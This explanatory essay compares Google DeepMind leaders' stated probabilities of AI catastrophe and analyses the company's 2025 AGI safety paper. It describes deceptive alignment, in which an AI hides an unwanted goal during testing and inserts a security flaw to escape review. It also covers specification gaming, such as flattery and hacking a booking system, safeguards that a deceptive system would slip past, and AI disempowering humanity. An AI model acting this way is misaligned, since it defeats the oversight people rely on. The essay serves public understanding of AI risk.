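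Events in September 2026 gave some support to Hassabis's worry that numbers mislead. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a laboratory such a figure "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty". Outsiders compared it with the risk of flying, and nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

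Hassabis could say that this happens when people publish a guess as if it were a measurement. But Hubinger also wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", so anyone who took the figure as a warning understood him correctly. Refusing to give a figure can also mislead people, if they take "non-zero" as reassurance.

Hassabis told a biographer that when he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk at all. He agreed with LeCun that there might be a safe way to build AI, and that control might even prove easier than people expected. But he did not see how LeCun concluded from this that people would build it safely. Nobody yet knew what the safe way was, he said, and even if LeCun found it, half the world might still build AI the wrong way.

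This argument is stronger than the appeal to disagreement because it explains where the remaining risk would come from. Better science could reduce the risk without removing it, since someone would still have to get every developer to use the safe method.

Hassabis is willing to estimate when AGI will arrive, though not the probability of catastrophe. He gave Allen a range of five to ten years for AGI and told him that the need for one or two more breakthroughs was a guess. Legg made the same distinction in 2011. It has some justification, because researchers can watch AI systems improve from year to year and extend the trend, but they have no comparable series of small catastrophes to extend. The warning shots that Hassabis described in Dublin may be the start of such a series.

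### "Non-zero" and "probably non-negligible"

The two adjectives he gave Fridman mean different things. A one-in-a-billion chance is "non-zero", and so is a 99% chance. Hinton could therefore accept the word, and so could everyone who thinks he is badly wrong, except people who are certain that nothing can go wrong.

Calling a risk "non-negligible" means that people can't reasonably ignore it. The threshold depends on what they stand to lose. A 1% chance of rain is negligible for a picnic, but a 1% chance of a crash is not negligible for an airline. Someone who calls a risk non-negligible therefore doesn't give a particular percentage, but does commit to doing something about it.

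Hassabis called the risk "definitely" non-zero but only "probably" non-negligible, which left open the possibility that it is small enough to ignore. That fits his view that controlling AI may turn out to be easy. People who quote him usually leave out the "probably," which makes him sound more certain than he was.

Reports of his later answers tend to give only "non-zero", as in TeamDay's summary of the Axios interview and the French headline from the launch of the DeepMind Institute in September 2026. These reports are weak evidence that he has become less worried, because he had also said only "non-zero" on Hard Fork, before the Fridman interview, and because the later versions are other people's condensed accounts of what he said. Leaving out "non-negligible" does weaken his argument for a duty to spend money on the risk. Every imaginable disaster has a non-zero probability, so he needs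 "non-negligible", or something close to it, to explain why this one deserves significant resources.

Hassabis came closest to an estimate in his conversation with the biographer, where he also used his strongest adjective for the risk. "I suspect the risk is significant," he said, before adding that he thought things would go OK "as long as we have the time to do it properly". This implies that he thinks catastrophe is less likely than not if people have enough time. He did not say how likely he thought people were to have that time, or what he would expect if they did not.

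Invented figures show how much this leaves open. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% if there is time to do the work properly and at 40% if there isn't. With an 80% chance of having the time, the overall risk is 12%:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%

If the chance of having enough time is only 40%, the overall risk is 26%. Someone with either view could describe the prospects in Hassabis's words. His later remarks about a race to the bottom and a closing window suggest that he grew more worried about having enough time, and in August 2026 he told his staff that AGI felt close. So his estimate of the overall risk, if he has one, may have risen while his public answer stayed the same.

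### Two kinds of danger

Right after the p(doom) question, Fridman asked whether Hassabis worried more about people abusing the technology or about AGI itself. Hassabis replied that the two dangers operate over different timescales and are equally important to address. He also said that they need different solutions, according to the notes on the interview in which he placed himself in the middle.

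The first danger is bad actors, from individuals to rogue states, using a general-purpose technology to do harm. Hassabis called this the "common garden variety" of problem. He strongly favours open science, and his company shared AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, with other scientists. Open access to more general systems helps well-meaning people build on them, but also lets bad actors misuse them. He told Fridman that he had not heard a clear solution to this problem.

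The other danger comes from the systems themselves. As they become more autonomous and closer to AGI, developers have to make sure they keep to their guardrails and stay under human control. Hassabis said this problem is connected to the first. For example, AI could give early warning of someone preparing a biological or nuclear attack, but only if that AI is itself reliable. He called the two together "a sort of interlocking problem" and thought it might require basic standards agreed internationally, at least between China and the United States.

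Hassabis's p(doom) answers do not separate the danger of people weaponising AI from the danger of systems slipping out of human control. Fridman's question covered any way civilisation might destroy itself, and Axios describes "doom" as a catch-all that includes both dangers. Two of Hassabis's unknowns, capability and speed, bear on either danger, while the third, how controllable the systems will be, mainly concerns the second. His "probably non-negligible" could therefore mean that each danger is non-negligible by itself or only that the two together are. His phrase "equally important to address" does not settle which he means, because a less likely danger can deserve equal effort if it is worse or harder to prevent.

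Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, wrote a clearer statement that week. He expected that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it", and then "most people could die". Christiano gave no percentage either, but he named one danger and the condition under which he expected it. Readers can therefore tell what would change his mind, which is much harder to do from Hassabis's adjectives.

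The two dangers have also started to overlap. At the Axios summit, Hassabis mentioned cyberattacks on power and water in the context of bad actors. Ten months later in Dublin, he talked about hacks that AI agents had carried out themselves. A disabled water system would cause much the same damage in either case, but tighter control over who can use a model does little to stop an agent from breaking into a network without being asked.

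### Lila Ibrahim and Koray Kavukcuoglu

Ibrahim said the probability was "not zero" and that anything further would be a guess. Fortune published her answer on 6 August 2026, the day after Hassabis announced his change of role. Royle reports that she attributed her caution to "the engineer in me". She was asked about extinction, a narrower event than the one Fridman had asked Hassabis about, and she did not go as far as "non-negligible". Her statement is therefore weaker, although she did say that it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk".

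Ibrahim applies the same rule to optimistic forecasts. She doubted Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots would make goods so cheap that money would not matter by 2036, and told Royle that she did not think anyone could really predict what a future state looks like. This makes her more consistent than Hassabis, who gives dates for AGI but does not give a probability of disaster.

Experience is part of why she worries without a number. She said the pandemic was a reminder that people do not always see catastrophes coming. She also recalled that she and her colleagues did not discuss the risks as they should have when they made investment decisions during earlier waves of technology. Both examples support preparing for dangers that nobody has measured, though neither helps to estimate the danger from AI.

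Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory, does not appear to have publicly estimated the probability of catastrophe, in numbers or in words. His November remark about keeping human oversight concerns loss of control, the second of Hassabis's dangers, but it does not indicate how likely Kavukcuoglu thinks that is.

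## The 2023 extinction statement and the 2025 paper on AGI safety

In 2023, Hassabis, Legg and Ibrahim all signed a one-sentence statement about extinction, and Legg co-wrote the company's 2025 paper on AGI safety. Both texts were drafted with more time than a reply to a podcaster allows, so their wording deserves a closer reading. Some headlines have claimed more than that wording supports.

### The sentence about extinction

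The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the 22-word statement on 30 May 2023. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

The introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The organisers wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took these risks seriously, meaning that people would know this and also know that others knew it. Hassabis gave his biographer a similar reason for signing.

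Hassabis, Legg and Ibrahim signed under their titles at Google DeepMind, as did the researchers David Silver and Ian Goodfellow. Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg, signed as chief executive of Inflection AI. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta, where LeCun then worked, had not signed.

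The signatories of the 2023 statement agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority, but the statement gives no probability. How much priority a danger deserves depends on how likely it is, how bad it would be and whether people can do anything about it. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could sign because the loss would be total, and so could someone who puts it at 40%. Someone who thought extinction was certain might refuse, because they would believe that nothing could reduce the risk.

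Signing the 2023 statement implies more than a belief that the risk is "non-zero", since hardly anyone who thought the chance was one in a billion would rank it with nuclear war. The statement is also specifically about extinction, a more exact event than the one Fridman asked Hassabis about. But it gives no time limit and does not mention AGI. It could cover both a plague that a terrorist designs with AI's help and a machine that escapes human control.

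The organisers went further than the statement when they headed their press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The headline compares the sizes of two risks, whereas the signatories had compared only the attention they deserve. Nuclear war would be a global priority even if it could not kill everyone, so placing extinction from AI beside it reveals little about how likely extinction is. The New York Times made a similar change when it reported that AI should count as a risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars".

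### "Permanently destroy humanity"

Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) on 2 April 2025, nearly two years after the statement. The 145-page paper sets out how the company intends to build AGI without causing severe harm. Legg is one of the 30 authors and Hassabis is not. The last author listed is Anca Dragan, who had signed the 2023 statement as a professor at Berkeley. Because the paper presents its plan as Google DeepMind's approach, it is better evidence of the company's position than an interview, though it does not show that Hassabis agreed with every sentence.

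"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" defines severe harm as harm from an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and deliberately leaves the threshold open. The definition excludes anything that happens regularly, such as crashes by self-driving cars. Existential risks that "permanently destroy humanity" are "clear examples of severe harm", and the paper leaves it to society to judge the cases in between. The researchers expect that AGI "could pose potential risk of severe harm".

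Some reporters combined the two passages. NDTV's *AI Could Achieve Human-Like Intelligence By 2030 And 'Destroy Mankind', Google Predicts* opens with the claim that the researchers predicted AGI could arrive by 2030 and "permanently destroy humanity". Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) used the authors' own phrase, "significantly harm humanity".

The NDTV headline does not follow from those two passages. Shah and colleagues place the destruction of humanity within a class of harms, and then say they expect that AGI could cause some harm of that class. They neither forecast that AGI will destroy humanity nor rule it out. "Predicts" is wrong in any case, because the phrase "could pose potential risk" is hedged three times.

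To find out whether the authors believe AGI could destroy humanity, we have to look at what they think might go wrong.

### Four ways for AI to cause harm

Shah and colleagues group the risks by the kind of precaution each one needs. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the company's announcement of the paper, illustrates misalignment with the film-ticket example in the table below. The other examples are from the paper.

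| Risk area | What goes wrong | Example | Does the plan address it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately makes the AI cause harm, against its developer's intent | A hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure | Yes |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm, against its developer's intent | Asked to book film tickets, it hacks the booking system to get seats that other people have taken | Yes |
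| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | It runs a power grid, does not know that a line needs maintenance, and burns the line out | No |
| Structural risks | People, organisations and AI systems interact badly, and no single one is at fault | AI systems take over more and more political and economic decisions until people have lost control | No |

The first two areas roughly match the two dangers Hassabis described to Fridman, bad actors and the AI systems themselves. The areas can overlap. For example, a misaligned system could recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the laboratory.

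The word "knowingly" covers more here than in ordinary speech. A system counts as knowing about a harm if the cause lies in the system itself or in its training, even if it could not state that cause. A program that has learned to reject loan applications from minority groups is therefore misaligned, and most misalignment in this sense does not involve machines rebelling. A chatbot that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has instead made a mistake, if nobody told it about the funeral.

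The authors leave mistakes out of the plan because they think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and introducing a system in stages, can handle most of them. They make two exceptions. A military might put AI in charge of something with extreme stakes because its rivals are doing so. An AI doing scientific research might also invent something disastrous without realising it. Their example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules of ordinary life. Scientists have already warned of its dangers, but an AI might have developed it without understanding those dangers.

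The 2025 paper leaves out structural risks for a different reason. One developer can do little about them, because reducing them often takes new norms or institutions. This is a large omission for anyone using the paper to judge the overall danger. The excluded risks include the gradual loss of human control and dictatorships that AI surveillance makes permanent, either of which could be an existential catastrophe that nobody intended.

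### The risk that worries the authors most

Shah and colleagues name deceptive alignment as the risk they are "most concerned about". A deceptively aligned AI system has a long-term goal that it knows its developers do not want, and it takes power away from people to achieve that goal. Until it can do so, it behaves well during testing.

The authors think three things have to come together to produce such a system:

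1. **Specification gaming.** The developers reward the wrong thing by accident, because it is hard to specify exactly what they want. For example, if people give higher marks to answers they agree with, a system learns to flatter them.
2. **Goal misgeneralisation.** The system learns a goal that fits everything it saw in training but leads to bad results in new situations.
3. **Planning.** The system becomes capable enough to work out, while it is running, how to reach its goal and how to appear harmless in the meantime.

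The paper's example is an AI that writes software. Human programmers review its work, and it earns a reward whenever one of its proposed changes goes into use. The developers want good code, but the system learns the goal of getting its changes accepted, and during training the two goals look the same. It takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it, they give it more permissions and check it less, and it works against its supervisors by inserting a security flaw that lets it put later changes into use without review.

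The paper comes closest to an estimate in discussing how likely each part of this process is. The authors think planning is "very likely to arise as capabilities increase" and describe specification gaming as "very common and hard to avoid". They are least sure about the second ingredient. They had seen systems learn wrong goals, but not yet long-term ones. They rate this step anywhere from "very unlikely to plausible", depending on how a system generalises from its training and where people use it.

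All three have to happen together, so deceptive alignment cannot be more likely than the least likely of them:

P(deceptive alignment) ≤ P(an unwanted long-term goal)

The paper does not state this inequality, but it follows from the authors' account. If the other two ingredients are close to certain, their assessment of deceptive alignment as a whole is about the same as their assessment of the second ingredient, "very unlikely to plausible". That range is wide, like the one Legg gave Kruel in 2011, but it is in words instead of numbers. Deceptive alignment would also not be enough for a disaster, because the system would still have to get past the company's other safeguards.

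Shah and colleagues conclude that the three ingredients could produce a model that "deliberately disempowers humanity". If people never regained their power, that would be an existential catastrophe, even if everyone survived. This passage does not specify that the loss of power would be permanent. Still, it is fair to report that the company's researchers think AGI could lead to an existential catastrophe, but not that they predict one.

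The 2025 paper's discussion of deceptive alignment ends with an AI seeking power and does not explain how, or whether, people would die. Legg's 2009 Halloween Scenario had a similar gap. The 2025 paper improves on it by explaining why a system might turn against its makers. In his slide, Legg had only assumed that nobody would know how to prevent this.

### The evidence dilemma

Shah and colleagues favour an approach they call "observe and mitigate" for most new technologies, in which a company releases a product in stages, watches for problems and fixes any that appear. They think regulating too early can do more harm than good, and they cite the deregulation of American airlines, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

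This approach fails for severe harm, because people cannot risk waiting for the first example. But a company that acts early has little evidence to go on, and may put its effort into precautions that are useless or counterproductive. The paper calls this the "evidence dilemma", a term from the first International AI Safety Report.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" calls for work now on dangers for which researchers can foresee how AI will acquire the necessary abilities. It defers other dangers until there is more evidence, when the worry may prove unfounded or the precautions may be easier to design. For example, it calls for preparing for AI systems that do the same kind of research as human scientists, but defers the risks of a system that rewrites its own internal settings directly.

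"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" plans for foreseeable risks "even before they start to appear likely". One reason is that safety research can take years and might not be ready in time if it began only once the danger looked probable. The paper's inclusion of a risk therefore doesn't mean that its authors expect it to happen.

Shah and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Its scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis before testing a bomb. The comparison supports acting before there is evidence of harm, but it also shows how much harder the problem is with AI. The physicists could calculate an answer from a theory of nuclear reactions. Shah and colleagues have no comparable theory of how an AI system acquires its goals, so their paper is, in their words, "a roadmap rather than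 a solution".

The plan is broadly to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them, and to train AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Other AI systems would help people check the results. In case the training fails, the company would also monitor its systems and limit what they can do, much as an employer might with an employee it does not fully trust. According to the April 2025 paper, early evidence suggested that existing models did not meaningfully increase a bad actor's ability to cause severe harm.

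### The assumptions behind the plan

The paper's summary lists four assumptions about how AI will develop. The main text adds a fifth, that companies will keep building advanced AI in broadly the present way, by training on ever more data with ever more computing power. According to the paper, the computing power used for the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If progress stalls, much of the plan becomes irrelevant, along with much of the danger. The paper acknowledges that if a new method replaces the present one, the plan would need rethinking from the beginning.

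They also assume that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. They looked for a principled argument that it would and did not find one. Chess programs kept improving past that level. By 2024 the best program had a rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882, which gives it an expected score of 98.8% against the player who set that record. Success at one game does not prove that a general system will go as far, but it is hard to see what would keep AI at the level of the best humans in every field.

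Shah and colleagues say they are highly uncertain about timing, but find it "plausible" that powerful AI will exist by 2030. They attribute their uncertainty to how widely forecasts differ. In a large 2016 survey, AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2061. That date was 2060 in a similar survey in 2022 and 2047 in another in 2023. They also cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, which found experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts. They conclude that the company needs precautions it can put in place at any time.

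Some reporters turned this uncertainty into a forecast too. *Google DeepMind Predicts AGI by 2030, Details Safety Plans in 145-Page Report* quotes the authors as writing "We anticipate the development of an Exceptional AGI" before the decade ends. The corresponding sentence in the paper instead defines "short timelines" as the development of such a system by the end of the decade.

The assumption with the most mathematics behind it is that AI might speed up its own development. Shah and colleagues use an economic model in which A stands for the efficiency of AI software. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c, the amount of research rises in step with A, and the model reduces to:

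dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β + 1)

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate depends on A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, so that the ratio λ/β is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls and each doubling takes longer.

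Erdil and colleagues, whose estimates the paper uses, put the ratio at 0.83 for computer chess, where the data are best. A ratio below 1 would mean a slowdown, but the standard error is 0.15, so the estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below 1. In four other areas of software, the median estimate was above 1, but again the difference was not statistically significant. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which makes it overestimate growth, and assumes that nobody buys more computers, which makes it underestimate growth. The paper concludes only that a runaway acceleration is plausible, and the evidence it cites does not support a stronger claim.

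The last assumption is that AI will not improve in sudden jumps. If today's chatbots turned overnight into a system that could replace all human workers, the authors think it "very likely" that they would have missed some major problem. They rely on progress coming in smaller steps, so that they can test their precautions after each one. They cite studies showing that researchers can predict a model's average score across many tests fairly well from the computing power used to train it. Performance on a single task sometimes jumps, but seldom from random guessing to over 90% correct.

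Shah and colleagues assume that AI progress will be smooth relative to computing power and research effort, but they don't claim it will be smooth over time. If AI systems did ten years of research in one year, progress could still be smooth by the first measure, while the people in charge would have a tenth of the time to react. Shah and colleagues recognize this problem and expect that AI would have to do much of the safety research as well. Whether that would work depends on whether AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else, which they consider hard to predict.

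### What the paper leaves out

Shah and colleagues focus on what they call "Exceptional AGI", a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The definition is loose, since people could easily disagree about which tasks make up a "wide range" and who counts as a skilled adult. This matters more for forecasts of when AGI will arrive than for the safety plan, because a system can be dangerous without meeting the definition. They accept that different harms require different abilities, and that these harms don't all become possible at a single level of capability. Google DeepMind tests for particular dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, before applying extra precautions against misuse.

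The 2025 paper sets aside the new dangers that superintelligence would bring, because its authors do not yet know what abilities such systems would have. They hope that already aligned AI systems will help align their more capable successors, and so on up to superintelligence. The early systems would have to share their developers' goals, since a system that is prevented from doing damage only by close monitoring might not try its best to make the next one safe.

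This limits what anyone can infer from the paper about extinction. Many of the best-known arguments that AI could cause extinction, including the one in Legg's thesis, concern machines far more intelligent than people. The paper covers systems moderately better than humans but postpones the case that worries many people most. Even if its plan worked perfectly, much of the risk that Hassabis and Legg have discussed could remain. The paper also describes its technical work as only half of what is needed, since safety also depends on government and on other companies taking similar precautions.

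Shah and colleagues give no overall probability of severe harm, and their method does not require one. They decide what to work on by asking how bad a harm would be and whether they can foresee the AI abilities that would cause it. They do compare some risks, for example judging severe harm "significantly less likely" to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment.

They also write that AGI's benefits outweigh its risks, provided that developers take appropriate precautions. This claim is hard to support without at least a rough idea of how likely the worst outcomes are. If the precautions left a 30% chance of losing everything, few people would accept that risk in return for better medicine and schools. So the authors must think the remaining risk would be fairly low, although they do not say how low. The company adds in its announcement that "even a small possibility of harm must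 be taken seriously and prevented", but does not say whether the possibility is in fact small.

### Jack Clark's response

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 407*, that little in the paper's plan surprised him, since the other leading laboratories were also combining several imperfect safeguards (Clark, 2025). He compared the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Combining them works only if the holes do not line up. A deceptively aligned system would deliberately look for gaps in its supervision, so it is more likely to get past every safeguard than if the failures were random.

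Clark commended Google DeepMind for its honesty about misalignment. He asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that it could not rule out its cars deciding to run over crowds of people, and that it considered this a long-term research challenge. Worried customers who turned to Chrysler would learn that its cars had the same problem. Clark was baffled that such warnings from the whole AI industry did not attract more attention, and noted that some people took them for clever marketing. He is not a neutral observer, because his own company issues similar warnings while building similar systems.

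## Whether the statements answer the same question

The statements from Google DeepMind's leaders differ in the event they describe, their assumptions and their time horizon. Nobody has put the same question to Legg, Hassabis and Ibrahim, and the two written texts address questions their writers chose. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a guide for general readers, describes "doom" as "in the eye of the beholder".

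| Statement | Event | Condition | Time window | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | Human extinction | Human-level AI exists (and is perhaps "badly done") | One year from its arrival | Two figures, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Statement on extinction, 2023 | Human extinction from AI | None given | None given | A call to give the risk priority, with no probability |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Severe harm, which includes extinction and some lesser disasters | AGI exists, at about the level of the top 1% of skilled adults | None given | "Could pose potential risk", with no probability |
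| Hassabis, 2025 | Civilisation destroys itself | None given | None given | "Definitely non-zero", "probably non-negligible" |
| Ibrahim, 2026 | Human extinction from AI | None given | None given | "Not zero" |

A speaker who gave no time window may still have had one in mind. Ibrahim could have been thinking of the whole future, or of the next thirty years, since Royle printed her answer just before Hinton's estimate for that period. None of the speakers said how much future safety work they were counting on.

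The events do fit inside one another. If human-level AI kills everyone within a year of arriving, AI has caused human extinction. Extinction would end civilisation, and the end of civilisation is severe harm by any definition. So for any one person, over any one period:

P(extinction within a year of human-level AI) ≤ P(extinction from AI) ≤ P(AI ends civilisation) ≤ P(severe harm from AI)

A figure for the narrowest event is therefore a minimum for all the others. Someone who gives 10% for a narrower event cannot consistently give 3% for a broader one that includes it. But a high figure for a broad event doesn't imply a high figure for a narrower one, because a person who is almost certain that AI will cause some severe harm may still think extinction very unlikely. Legg gave his 5% for the narrowest event, so it is a stronger claim than it looks.

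His figures, however, assume that human-level AI already exists. To compare them with the other statements, we have to multiply them by the chance that it is developed.

### Legg's figures without their condition

Legg gave Kruel a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. Combining this with his two values for extinction within a year gives the chance of extinction by about 2029:

50% × 5% = 2.5%

50% × 50% = 25%

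Legg did not do this multiplication, and the results are not his forecast. By the same calculation, his 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018 gives 0.5% to 5% by 2019, and his 90% chance by 2050 gives 4.5% to 45% by 2051.

Human-level AI did not arrive by 2018, so someone who had held Legg's dates could then have ruled out the 10% chance that it would. The chance of its arrival by 2028 would then be 40 in 90, or about 44%, and the range for extinction would fall slightly, to between 2.2% and 22%.

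All these results depend on assumptions that Legg did not make or made only in part. His dates assumed no wars or disasters and favourable political and economic conditions, so the true chance of human-level AI by 2028 should have been somewhat below 50%. The multiplication also treats human-level AI as equally dangerous whenever it arrives, so the results are too low if an early arrival is more dangerous because researchers have had less time to prepare. The results also leave out any extinction that takes longer than a year.

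Legg did not indicate that he favoured either end of the range from 2.5% to 25%, so choosing any midpoint is arbitrary. The ordinary average is about 14%, while the geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer for estimates that differ by a large factor, is about 8%.

A much larger correction may be necessary if Legg kept Kruel's condition that the AI be "badly done". Call the chance of that q, and suppose that well-made AI kills nobody:

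P(extinction by about 2029) = 50% × q × (5% to 50%)

If q is one half, the range falls to between 1.25% and 12.5%. If it is one fifth, the range is 0.5% to 5%.

Here q should be the chance that at least one AI system is badly made, not the share of systems that are, because one bad system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose five laboratories all reach human level by 2028, and each independently has a one-in-five chance of building its system badly. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and the range becomes 1.7% to 17%. Under the definition Kruel later adopted, which covered any self-modifying AGI that nobody had proved harmless, q would be close to 100% and the correction would almost disappear.

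The range of 2.5% to 25% may not be Legg's current view. He still gives even odds of AGI by 2028, but now for "minimal AGI", and he has not repeated the extinction figures since 2011.

### What all of them could accept

Legg, Hassabis and Ibrahim all said, in different ways, that they did not know the size of the risk. Even Hinton, who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, described such figures to CNN as "just making a wild guess", according to Axios. People who give numbers therefore express nearly the same uncertainty as those who refuse to.

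"Non-negligible" fits every figure from 5% to 50% and from 2.5% to 25%. Even 0.5%, the lowest of the results for 2029, would be hard to call negligible when everyone alive could die. Hassabis could therefore accept any of these figures without contradicting himself. But someone could also call a risk of 0.1% or 80% non-negligible, so his use of the word doesn't support Legg's values in particular.

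Hassabis said "probably", which left open the possibility that the risk is small enough to ignore. Neither of Legg's figures is that small, so the statements are in slight tension. But they do not contradict each other, because Legg said "maybe" twice and did not exclude lower values.

"Not zero" fits an even wider range of probabilities, so Ibrahim's answer could not show "just how likely she thinks that doomsday scenario actually is", although Royle introduced it that way. Axios reported in September 2026 that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade, although Hubinger put the chance at over 10% that month.

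The founders also broadly agree about timing. Hassabis said in an interview that when they started DeepMind in 2010, they expected AGI to take around 20 years, and that he thought they were "pretty much on track". Different timelines are therefore unlikely to explain why Legg gave figures and Hassabis refused to.

### Where they part

The clearest disagreement is over whether to name figures at all. Hassabis's objection about precision in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview mostly doesn't apply to Legg's answer, since few people would take "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for a measurement. Hassabis also complained that he did not know how people were getting their numbers. That applies more to Legg, who gave Kruel no calculation for either value.

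Hassabis could have given two figures far apart, as Legg did, and still have complained about false precision. He has not explained why he didn't. One good reason would be that people repeat such figures without the caveats, as they have done with Legg's.

Instead of using a number or an adjective, a speaker can compare AI catastrophe with another risk. LeCun thinks any guess is a wild one, yet Axios quotes him as saying that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This is more informative than "non-zero", because someone who thinks AI doom is the more likely of the two would have to reject it.

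The statements also differ in which dangers they cover. All five would cover an AI system killing everyone six months after AI reaches human level, but Legg's figures would not cover the same disaster if it happened five years after.

Suppose that terrorists use AI to design a plague, and it kills a tenth of humanity. This is severe harm, the subject of the 2025 paper, but not extinction. Whether Hassabis's answer covers it depends on whether civilisation survives. Or suppose that people gradually hand their decisions over to AI systems until nobody can take them back. Shah and colleagues would class this as a structural risk and leave it outside their plan. Because nobody has died, neither Legg's figures nor Ibrahim's "not zero" covers it.

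Some of the wider harms can also happen without AGI, and this changes the calculation. Legg's event needs human-level AI by definition, so a single multiplication is enough. For severe harm, there is a second term to add:

P(severe harm) = P(AGI) × P(severe harm, given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(severe harm, given no AGI)

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in some period, and that the chance of severe harm is 20% if it arrives and 4% if it doesn't. The total chance of severe harm is then 10% plus 2%, or 12%. Someone who worries mainly about hackers and engineered diseases may think much of the risk comes from the case where AGI doesn't arrive. News that AGI was decades away would then lower their estimate only slightly, but it would lower Legg's estimate for 2029 almost to zero.

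Hassabis and Legg seem to disagree again about whether people can solve the problem. Hassabis told his biographer that things would go OK if people had time to do the work properly. Legg was much more pessimistic in 2009. Wood reported that he presented the Halloween Scenario, in which promising AGI designs arrive before any practical theory of safety.

Hassabis was describing what he expects if there is enough time, and Legg was describing a world in which there isn't, so one person could hold both views. Their views have also become more similar since. By 2023 Legg thought there was a 70% chance of solving alignment within five years, and by 2026 Hassabis was warning that time was running out.

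Their views on how to organise the work are harder to reconcile. Hassabis hopes for a single collaboration like CERN, while Legg in 2009 wanted several competing teams under one parent organisation. But Legg was criticising an attempt to build one provably correct system, so a CERN-like project that tried many designs might have satisfied him. Both men would slow the work when a dangerous machine is close. Hassabis's plan would require governments to cooperate, which he admitted was difficult in the current political climate.

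### What one of the 2025 paper's authors estimates

Thirty people signed the 2025 paper, which they could do without agreeing on a probability. Readers cannot tell from it what probability Legg or the lead author, Rohin Shah, would give.

EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that Turner, one of the paper's 23 core contributors, has since put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three. He gave the figure at a summit on 23 October 2026, calling it an intuitive judgement based on his experience in AI safety, and did not derive it from a formal model. He added that it "depends on what we do next."

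Turner's figure is compatible with the paper he worked on, which says that AGI "could pose potential risk of severe harm". That is true whether the chance of extinction is one in three or one in a thousand. The paper's claim that the benefits of AGI outweigh its risks is less obviously compatible with such a high figure, but it assumes that developers take appropriate precautions, and Turner evidently thinks they are not taking enough. He wants the leading companies to slow their largest training runs to give safety researchers more time, while smaller laboratories and businesses carry on.

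This doesn't prove that the paper's other authors privately hold similar views. Turner spoke more than eighteen months after they published it, and he may have been less worried in April 2025. He had also left the company, though for a different reason. He explains in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that he could not stay "in good conscience" after Google signed a contract with the Pentagon. According to EconoTimes, he objected that the deal lacked restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

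Turner has also given the same figure for different events. In an essay for the Guardian on 14 September, he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, without giving a time limit in that passage. Less than six weeks later, he gave one in three as the chance that AI would kill humanity within ten years. An AI system could take over without killing everyone, and it could take longer than ten years, so the October figure should normally be lower. Turner may have become more worried in the meantime, or he may think that a takeover would almost certainly come soon and kill everyone. Most likely, "one in three" is his rough measure of how bad the situation is, and he did not recalculate it for each audience.

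The event being estimated changed again in news coverage. The Hindi daily Jagran (2026) describes his October estimate as a 33% chance that AI destroys human civilisation. People could survive the collapse of civilisation, and "33%" sounds more exact than "one in three".

Turner's figure of one in three is above the range of 2.5% to 25% for 2029, but it covers ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 4% a year, or about 11% by October 2029, which is well inside the range. Less of the risk would probably fall in the first three years, though, because Turner is worried about systems more capable than today's.

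## Whether the chance can be given as a number

Most figures for the chance of an AI catastrophe, including Legg's and Turner's, are based on judgement rather than calculation, but they still have some value.

### The case for refusing

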